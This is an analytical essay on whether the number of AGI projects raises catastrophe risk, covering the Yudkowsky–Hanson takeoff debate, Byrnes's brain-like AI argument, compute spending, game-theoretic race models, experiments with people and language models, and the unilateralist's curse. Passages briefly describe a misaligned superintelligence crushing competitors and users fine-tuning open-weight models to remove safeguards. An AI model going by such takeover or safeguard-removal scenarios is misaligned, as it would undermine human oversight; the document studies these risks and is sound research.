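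Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, has suggested that well-behaved AIs could limit a misaligned AI's growth by first taking the opportunities it would need, such as badly secured computers or unexploited markets. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubted this in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), because a superintelligence may still find many opportunities that mediocre AIs had missed. He argued that adding intermediate generations of AI would not help unless the steps between them were much smaller than he thought plausible. He also cited the physicist Michael Nielsen's worry that a world of many powerful AIs could end in disaster because nobody could coordinate to control destructive technologies.

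### Scoring the predictions

Neither man's main claim has been fully tested, but both also made smaller predictions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored several of these in 2023 by asking whether the fifteen years after the debate would have surprised a reader of Hanson or a reader of Yudkowsky more.

| Prediction, phrased so that Yudkowsky agrees | Who did better | Complication or objection |
|---|---|---|
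| Cyc is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky | Cyc still has customers |
| AI will arrive before computer emulations of scanned human brains | Yudkowsky | Both men were very unsure about dates |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Developers still train most new language models from scratch |
| Improvements to one AI project will not help others much | Hanson | Yudkowsky may have meant changes inside a trained AI, which are harder to transfer |
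| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Researchers' time may have been scarcer than chips |
| Human knowledge matters little if the architecture is right | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without human games, but language models learn from human writing |
| A few deep insights separate AI from human level | Unclear | The transformer is simple, but making it work well took many small refinements |

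The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall. His lead is larger on the question of small teams, because Yudkowsky's two clear wins have almost no bearing on it. For a lone team to take off, Yudkowsky would need to be right about the three predictions that Hanson won. AI designs converged on neural networks, and largely on the transformer, so an advance in one laboratory was soon useful in the others. This convergence also makes it easier for small teams to follow a leader, even if it makes it harder for them to become one.

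In the comments, readers disagreed most about knowledge sharing and computing power. One was astonished that the reviewer had sided with Hanson on sharing, because two language models trained separately seemed to have no practical way of learning from each other's internal workings. Another listed several techniques for transferring knowledge between networks. Averaging two networks' parameters works if they share the early part of their training, and a model can also learn from another model's outputs. The first reader thought the shared-training requirement was too restrictive. But an AI project can catch up without access to a rival model's internal workings, because it needs only the rival's published design or outputs.

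On computing power, the reviewer pointed to AlexNet, the image-recognition network usually credited with starting the deep learning boom in 2012. Its main ideas were old, and its makers succeeded by running them on graphics chips. The reviewer estimated that between 2012 and 2020, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 44, while the computing used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. One commenter replied that researchers in 2008 could have had a small GPT model working within a year if they had received the recipe, but would have needed many years to invent the recipe if they had received only today's chips.

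The commenter may well be right that ideas were scarcer than chips. But a small team needs both, and the enormous cost of chips can exclude it even if it has the best ideas in the field. The same commenter observed in 2023 that any technology company with the right expertise could usually find enough money to get near the frontier. That has become much harder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before.

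Yudkowsky has since blamed the dependence on computing power on researchers' limitations. If he is right, cleverer people could have found a method that needs less computing power, and someone still might.

### Byrnes's "brain in a box in a basement"

Byrnes thinks the cheaper way exists, and he cites the human brain as proof. In his view, the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a more or less uniform learning system whose design has to fit in a small genome. People with this one design have invented farming, science and rockets without anyone redesigning their brains for each task. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core and that large language models (LLMs) lack it. He thinks developers have been compensating with enormous amounts of computing and engineering, and that LLMs will never become superintelligent.

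From this, Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AI could reach human level after training on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing used to train the LLMs of 2022. Taking GPT-4 as the baseline, that is about 2 × 10²² operations. A commenter on his post estimated that about 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps the number a human brain performs in a lifetime, would cost roughly $200,000. At that price, Byrnes's training run would cost around $13,000.

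Byrnes also thinks that once a brain-like AI was doing anything impressive, making it superintelligent would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, which ten people could finish within three years. By contrast, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, assumes millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes puts the time between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence at two years or less, and would not rule out a single training run that covers the whole distance. He guesses that the method itself is probably 5 to 25 years away.

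This is a fast, local takeoff that does not need recursive self-improvement. Byrnes uses a formula from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

An AI's rate of improvement can be modelled as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In Yudkowsky's scenario, improvement speeds up because the AI adds its own growing ability to the optimisation power. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once somebody finds the right method, so an ordinary research group could supply enough effort. He argues that the dangerous step is already over by the time an AI can do brilliant AI research.

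If Byrnes is right, ranking projects by staff and computing power is a poor way to judge how dangerous they are. The projects to watch would be obscure groups publishing toy models, and their work would look like a niche interest until shortly before it succeeded. Byrnes thinks that once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch.

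That last figure seems to strongly support counting projects, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of Byrnes's argument, because he also expects the first superintelligence to be able to crush all competition. If it is misaligned, the other groups never get to build their own. They add to the danger mainly if the first project keeps control of its AI but does not use it to stop them. Before that point, the risk depends on how many groups are looking for the method and how careful the group that finds it is.

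### Replies to Byrnes

Byrnes argued that a much better method could still be undiscovered even with so much money at stake, because important ideas can be simple in hindsight and still take decades to find. He compared the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that nobody had solved despite a $1 million prize. Others expect LLM agents, rather than people, to discover the new method, but Byrnes expected LLMs to remain helpful research tools, like search engines, and never to become autonomous researchers. If LLM agents do find it, the largest developers have a good chance of being first, since they can run the most agents.

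Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, wrote the most detailed reply in the comments. Greenblatt expected people to build weak, inefficient versions of any new method first, and perhaps to combine them with LLMs. An early version might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. At the prices Greenblatt assumed, training it would cost about $200 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford but a group in a basement could not. Greenblatt thought a large developer would use a very large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

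They also drew different lessons from AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing itself. Byrnes noted that getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took very little more. Greenblatt estimated that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play took perhaps 30 to 300 times more computing. If Byrnes's starting figure of $13,000 were right, a 300-fold increase would raise the cost to only about $4 million, which would do little to exclude small teams. They disagree more about whether the first working version would be anywhere near as efficient as a brain.

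Another commenter argued that because evolution improves a design in small steps that each have to be useful, the brain should contain many separate innovations, perhaps twenty, and each one would give a somewhat better AI. Byrnes replied that an AI with only some of them might do nothing that LLMs could not already do, so nobody would be impressed until it was nearly finished. This is possible, but it makes his theory hard to test in advance, because he predicts no impressive brain-like AIs until one is nearly finished. A reader of *Foom and Doom 1* on another site complained that Byrnes had justified his controversial claims only by intuition.

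In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new method. He estimates a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years, based only on the nine years since the transformer appeared. But he expects frontier laboratories to apply their computing power to any such advance almost at once, since they already own the chips. A small team's discovery would then make large developers more dangerous, much as Google's publication of the transformer helped OpenAI. To reach AGI first, the small team would have to keep its method secret or finish before anybody noticed.

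### How much computing research needs

A small team lacks more than the money to train a final model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using documents the Chinese companies published when they went public.

| Developer | Spending on computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
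|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and unreleased models. The estimates are rough, but in every case the developer spent far more on finding out what worked than on training the finished models. A team that hopes to overtake the leading developers has to pay for that exploration too, unless its ideas are good enough that it rarely tests a bad one.

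Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' computing probably can't overcome that disadvantage by having better ideas, though a big algorithmic breakthrough could change that. Large developers can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers, and they produced modern transformer-based language models and reasoning models. Scarce computing does encourage smaller laboratories to be efficient and take risks that a larger developer might avoid. Hobbyists and small startups face a gap far wider than tenfold.

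Small experiments can also understate an innovation's value. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 by removing them from models and measuring the loss. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient over that period. At small scale, the tested innovations accounted for less than a factor of ten. Most of the gains come from innovations that help more as training runs grow, according to the group's summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (MIT FutureTech). A team with a few chips could therefore try an idea as good as the transformer and see only a modest benefit.

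The same limit would apply to an AI improving itself in a basement. It might write better code but still need far more hardware to test the changes or benefit from them. An AI that already had a large cluster would be better placed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that algorithmic progress that depends on scale can support arguments either for or against an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

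Byrnes examined the same subject in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) and did not change his mind. In a note added to his original post that July, he argued that insofar as LLMs have improved through a long series of algorithmic advances, this is because they rely so heavily on data and computing, and that a brain-like AI would not. All the evidence about experiments comes from the current kind of neural network. It is a strong reason to discount a small team that is trying to build a better LLM with a fraction of the leaders' chips. The spending figures are much weaker evidence against a team with a truly different method. The best reason to doubt such a team is Greenblatt's, that early versions of a new method are usually inefficient.

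## A model of the race to build AI first

Even a project with no chance of building AGI may push the leading developers to cut back on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) links this pressure to the number of projects. It cites Fitzgerald and colleagues' count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns, and adds that whoever is willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. Whether 72 competitors are worse than four depends on how each one affects the others' choices.

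Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a simple mathematical model of this. In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
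- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works.

The letter e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The value of μ determines how much capability matters compared with precautions. If μ is 1, skipping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If μ is 5, it helps only a fifth as much.

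In this model, one team is certain to win and only its AI gets built, so extra teams do not add draws from Scher's urn. The number of teams matters only through its effect on how careful the winner is. In the notation used earlier, the model concerns only b.

### Why the leader's safety depends on its lead

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Their analysis is easiest to follow when every team knows every other team's capability.

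Suppose the most capable team leads the second by Δ and chooses a safety level s. The second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, because it has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions. If it does this and wins, its expected payoff is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

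s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to win as safely as possible, so it picks the highest safety level that meets this condition:

s = Δ/e if Δ is less than e, and s = 1 otherwise.

With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to win by taking even fewer precautions. With e = 0.5, the same lead lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.6.

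In this model, the most capable team always wins the race, and the second most capable team determines how dangerous that win is. Teams ranked third or lower have no effect, so adding a team changes the risk only if it ranks first or second.

To get the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. When μ is no greater than e, the chance of disaster is

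1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

For larger values of μ, some leads are big enough for the leader to be completely safe, and the chance of disaster becomes

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) × [1 − (1 − e/μ)ⁿ⁺¹].

Both expressions rise with n, so when capabilities are public, every additional team drawn from the same range makes a disaster more likely.

### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also solved two other cases. In one, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

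Teams that know nothing all choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also takes an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = μ/(en). If there are at most μ/e teams, all of them are completely safe. Each team beyond that number raises the risk.

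In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x then chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams are more careful. The table gives the chance of disaster in all three cases for μ = 1 and e = 0.5.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
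| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 72 | 97.2% | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The comparisons between cases are more informative than these figures, which are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues chose the rules for simplicity, and nobody has measured μ or e. Ignorance is never worse than either kind of knowledge, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take extra risks.

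Adding teams lowers the risk of disaster in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams but 1.3% for five. Only the weaker teams take risks in this case, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins.

Armstrong and colleagues did not think this exception had much practical use. They recommended encouraging teams to merge. They noted that splitting a team would help only in very specific circumstances, and only if the new teams could somehow be made to forget one another's capabilities.

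### Seventy-two equal teams, or four capable ones

The effect of a crowded field is easiest to see with public capabilities and μ = 1. If the capabilities of n teams are random points on a line of length 1, they divide it into n + 1 pieces with the same average length. The gap between the top two teams is one of these pieces, so the leader's expected lead is 1/(n + 1). That is 1/3 for two teams, 1/6 for five and about 0.014 for 72. With e = 1, the chance of disaster is 1 minus the expected lead.

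However, the 72 real projects ranged from tiny groups to subsidiaries of some of the world's largest companies. Suppose four of them have capabilities anywhere between 0 and μ, and the other 68 are close to zero. The leader's expected lead is then about 0.2, the same as if the 68 did not exist.

| Field (e = 1, all capabilities known) | Expected lead when μ = 1 | Chance of disaster when μ = 1 | Chance of disaster when μ = 5 |
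|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams | 0.33 | 67% | 19% |
| 5 teams | 0.17 | 83% | 39% |
| 72 teams, all drawn from the full range | 0.014 | 98.6% | 93% |
| 72 teams, of which only 4 are capable | 0.2 | 80% | 33% |

This holds even if the 68 weak teams have some capability. If μ is 1 and their capabilities go up to 0.1, one of them can finish in the top two only if at least three of the four capable teams also fall below 0.1, which happens in fewer than one race in 250. A fifth capable team would raise the chance of disaster from 80% to 83%. Each additional capable team adds less risk as their number grows. Going from two equal teams to three adds about 8 percentage points, while going from 71 to 72 adds 0.02 points.

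The last column is probably more realistic, because a frontier model costs so much to develop that skipping precautions can make up for only a small part of the difference between a leading company and a small project. This also weakens the warning that the most reckless project may finish first. In the model, skipping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, so when μ is 5, a team more than 1 behind the leader in capability cannot win even if the leader takes every precaution.

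Weak teams can still push the leaders to cut safety if the leaders overestimate them. Suppose each of the four capable teams knows only its own capability, x, and, with e = 1 and μ = 1, chooses a safety level of x/n, where n is the number of serious competitors it believes are in the race, including itself. The winner's capability averages 0.8. If all four know that they have only three serious rivals, the winner's average safety level is 0.8/4, or 0.2. If they think that all 72 projects are as promising as their own, it is 0.8/72, or about 0.011, and the chance of disaster rises from 80% to 99%, even though the 68 weak projects are no more capable than before. A press release or a large funding round that makes a hopeless project look serious could do some harm, and accurate public information about which projects are credible could reduce it.

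Even among capable teams, whether adding more of them raises the risk depends on how capability is distributed. The leader's choice of s = Δ/e does not require capabilities to be spread evenly between 0 and μ, but the result that the lead shrinks as teams are added does. Under an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of increasingly rare and capable teams, the expected lead is the same whether there are two teams or 72. Under a power law, the lead grows with the number of teams, as in the discussion of Hanson's list, so more entrants could make the winner safer in this model.

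Making the rivals less hostile would help a few capable teams more than many equal ones. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added to the model an agreement under which the winner gives away a fixed share of its profits. If the firms pledge half of the prize to causes they value as highly as their own success, their effective enmity halves. With μ = 1 and an initial e of 1, this cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 61% for four teams, but only from 98.6% to 97.3% for 72 equal ones.

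### Later models that vary the number of teams

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single choice of a safety level with a long race and a population of teams that learn. Teams need a certain number of steps to reach "AI supremacy" in some field and win a large prize. An unsafe team avoids the cost of precautions and works v times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. In most of the simulations, 100 teams raced repeatedly and tended to copy the strategies that had earned the most.

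When the prize is close, everyone does better if all teams are safe than if all are unsafe, provided that p is greater than 1 − 1/v. But players come to favour safety only if

p > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × v), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

and N is the number of teams in each race. A safe team gets part of the prize only if every other team is safe too, and its share is then 1/N. An unsafe team always finishes first or ties for first, so it shares the prize only with other unsafe teams. Averaged over every possible mix of strategies, the unsafe team's share is N × H_N times as large as the safe team's.

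If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, everyone is better off with safety once the chance of a setback exceeds 33%. But with two teams in each race, teams favour safety only when that chance is above 78%. The threshold rises to 94% with five teams, and the same formula gives 99.8% for 72. Between 33% and the higher threshold, the population learns to behave unsafely, which leaves everyone worse off. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and one is enough to win the race. Their result for short races barely changed when a setback also hurt the safe teams. When the prize was a long way off, safe strategies did much better, because steady earnings along the way mattered more than finishing first.

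Every team in the model is equally capable, so the result seems to support judging risk by the number of projects only when those projects are similarly capable. In the model, any team that drops its precautions immediately becomes faster than all the safe ones, but a two-person project that did this would not become faster than Google. The 94% threshold could describe a race among five frontier companies, while the 99.8% threshold applies only if all 72 projects are serious contenders.

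In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) made the simulated players unequal in another way, by giving a few of them many rivals and most of them only a few. Unsafe behaviour became much less common than when everyone competed with everyone else. Its frequency hardly changed on a regular grid, where every player had the same number of neighbours. This suggests that counting competitors can overstate the pressure to be unsafe, although the players differed only in their connections and not in their capability.

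Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it to speed and raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. The result about splitting implies more risk if one large developer breaks up into several, or if a new company takes a sizeable share of the world's chips. It has little bearing on a hobbyist, who takes almost nothing from the pool.

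Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between identical laboratories. The race covers a takeoff period that starts with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. It gains the full advantage of finishing earlier but counts only its own share of the damage its speed might cause. In the model, three competing laboratories complete the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

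Gan chose the strength of the competition so that three laboratories would each devote half of their computing power to capability research. With that setting, going from two serious rivals to four raises the share from 11% to 95%, the most the model allows. With five, it stays at 95%. But the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrations. If the takeoff were short enough or the chance of catastrophe low enough, using half for capability research would not be an equilibrium, however strong the competition.

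Gan also found that perfectly open research would slow the laboratories to the pace of the common rule, because a laboratory that publishes every finding immediately gains no lead by speeding up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, equally capable teams have no lead and take no precautions, because they can still get ahead by cutting safety. Real releases are late and incomplete, which restores some of the incentive to race.

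### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

All these results come from equations or simulations. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race, but only with two players at a time. In each round, a participant chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

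Unsafe choices also added to the risk that the winner would suffer a setback. For someone who always chose unsafe development, this risk reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would choose more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gambling task, did not predict unsafe choices.

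Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. People were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, this raised the odds by roughly 80%, with the other factors at their baseline values. Being ahead made people more careful. If both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This second finding is less certain, because it only just reached statistical significance and lost it when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. Both patterns need a new test, because the researchers looked for them only after their original predictions had failed.

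The effect of a lead fits the rule s = Δ/e, under which a leader who is further ahead takes more precautions. But the players started level, and a player who fell behind could make up half a step in any round where the leader played safe. The experiment therefore resembles a contest between two frontier companies more than one between a frontier company and a small project. It cannot show whether a competitor with no hope of winning would become reckless, or whether the leader would care if it did.

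In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same two-player game to seven language models and compared their choices with those of the people in the experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Individual people varied much more than repeated runs of most models did.

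Pham and colleagues then ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using two small OpenAI models as the players.

| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of competitors grew. Pham and colleagues caution that this does not cleanly test the effect of group size, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed along with the number of competitors. The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

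Small models also probably do not understand the game well. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model that Pham and colleagues examined, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. These results are weak evidence about real companies, and neither experiment put people in a race with more than two players.

### Two firms that can respond to each other

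In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the others, but real companies can watch their rivals and change course. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. That month, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

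Each firm in their model can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, between these two. Whenever the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single disaster rate that summarises how costly the risk makes racing:

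- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, they might both race or both keep pace with safety knowledge, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed cannot.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Two firms can therefore keep racing when the danger is moderate, even though both would prefer to slow down. When the danger is greater, slowing down can be worthwhile for each of them.

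Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that keeps a new model secret for some time can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the middle range, pacing may then last only if the delay before release is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found almost the opposite, that information increases danger, but teams in their model can use information only to judge how much safety to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to catch a rival that breaks an understanding. In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops cannot restart, and high risk combined with poor monitoring can produce a war of attrition in which each firm waits for the other to stop first.

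Both models have only two firms, as do several others in this literature. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which treats the race as a contest between the United States and China, acknowledges that private actors and smaller states may also be taking part. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the risk depends only on the more capable firm, so a follower developing at full speed does not directly add to the risk until it catches up. An agreement to slow down would therefore not need to include a small project far behind the frontier, unless that project could close the gap quickly or hide its progress.

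## The unilateralist's curse: when one project's misjudgement is enough

Extra teams can make a disaster more likely even without the competition that creates the danger in race models, and even when every developer cares only about the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which several agents can each take a step that affects everyone, without the others' consent. Each agent estimates the step's value with some error, and the most optimistic one can take the step alone, however many others rightly hold back.

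One of their examples is Australia's rabbits. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, decided that a few "could do little harm" and imported a dozen or two from England. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The model

Suppose N agents are considering the same initiative. Its true value, V, doesn't depend on who undertakes it. Each agent sees only V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the total is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, an agent wrongly approves a harmful initiative with probability

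p = 1 − F(−V),

and the chance that at least one of N independent agents does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1, an agent goes wrong only when its error is above +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes wrong is about 58% with five agents and about 97% with twenty.

| True value of the step | 1 agent | 5 agents | 20 agents | 72 agents |
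|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | over 99.99% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% | 81% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 9% |

Nobody in this model is selfish, and estimates are too low as often as they are too high, but the two kinds of error have different effects. If the step were worth +1, a group of five would fail to take it only if all five were too pessimistic, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

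The formula looks like the one for total risk, but in Scher's urn, chance determined separately whether each AI was aligned or misaligned. In this model, the step is equally harmful whoever takes it, and only the projects' judgements of it vary.

The −1 is measured in units of the typical error, so it can apply even when the harm at stake is an existential catastrophe. Suppose developers agree to release a system only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000, and the true chance is 1 in 100. If one standard deviation of error is a factor of ten, the top row of the table applies unchanged. Errors that large are plausible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites survey data in which between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 10% or more, and the rest put it lower. People who disagree this much about AI in general could easily disagree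 as much about a particular system.

### Training and releasing a dangerous system

For an AGI developer, the step could be training a system it might be unable to control, or publishing the weights (the trained parameters) of a system it already has. Publication fits the unilateralist's curse well because it is irreversible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall open weights after release, and that users can remove the built-in safeguards by training the model further. Each developer also makes the decision alone, with no shared standards, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, but hundreds of versions without the safeguards have appeared since its release.

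Training is easier to undo, since a developer that notices a problem can delete the model. Bostrom and colleagues consider the curse milder for reversible steps, although the harm may come before anyone notices the problem. *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems* (2025), a blog post, imagines nine laboratories that build safe AGIs and one that builds a misaligned AGI, and calls it unclear how long people who mostly see safe systems would take to realise that an unsafe one existed.

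Training also fits the model less well because its value depends on who does it. A careful developer might keep control of a system that a careless one would lose. If the developers who underestimate the danger are also the ones who handle it badly, the model understates the harm.

### How many judgements count?

Only agents that are able to take the step count towards N. If all 72 projects in Fitzgerald and colleagues' survey could build a dangerous system, and doing so were worth −1, at least one would almost certainly go ahead. If only four could, the chance would be about 50%, and the other 68 would add nothing to it, however poor their judgement. This supports the credibility argument but is not very reassuring, because the first few capable projects account for most of the increase in that chance. Going from one to four adds 34 percentage points, while going from 20 to 72 adds only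 3.

N, the number of actors able to act alone, can also be larger than the number of projects. In another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one mentions it at a conference. Similarly, any employee of an AGI project who can copy the model's weights can release them. Merging several projects into one would not remove the curse if hundreds of employees had that access.

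The agents' errors are also unlikely to be independent, since developers draw on much of the same evidence. The next table shows the results when a shared source accounts for half or all of the variance in their errors.

| Agents (true value −1) | Independent errors | Half shared | Entirely shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 16% |

If the errors are entirely shared, twenty developers are no more likely to take the step than one. But when the shared evidence is misleading, all twenty approve the step. The surveys suggest that researchers' errors are far from entirely shared, since researchers disagree widely despite having access to much the same literature.

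Self-selection works in the other direction if the people whom Yudkowsky thought too optimistic about building AGI are also too optimistic about its safety. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working-paper version, treats this optimism as a separate problem, because it can cause a mistake even when there is only one agent. It adds to the risk from the curse. If every founder overrates the step by one standard deviation, the chance that at least one of five founders takes it is 97%, the same as with twenty unbiased agents.

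Bostrom and colleagues mention that some people cannot take a step now only because they once judged it a bad idea and never developed the ability. Suppose 100 people could have led a credible AGI project, and only the five most optimistic did. Counting only five projects would understate the danger, because their leaders were selected for optimism from a group of 100. This selection matters less if founders revise their views as they learn more about their systems.

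### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this situation should reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to cancel the curse. To apply it, agents can share their evidence and reasoning, adjust their own estimates to account for the curse, or keep their opinions but let the group decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would help a good deal.

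| Rule for five agents with independent errors | Chance of taking a step worth −1 |
|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% |
| The tallest decides | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% |
| The average of all five estimates decides | 1% |

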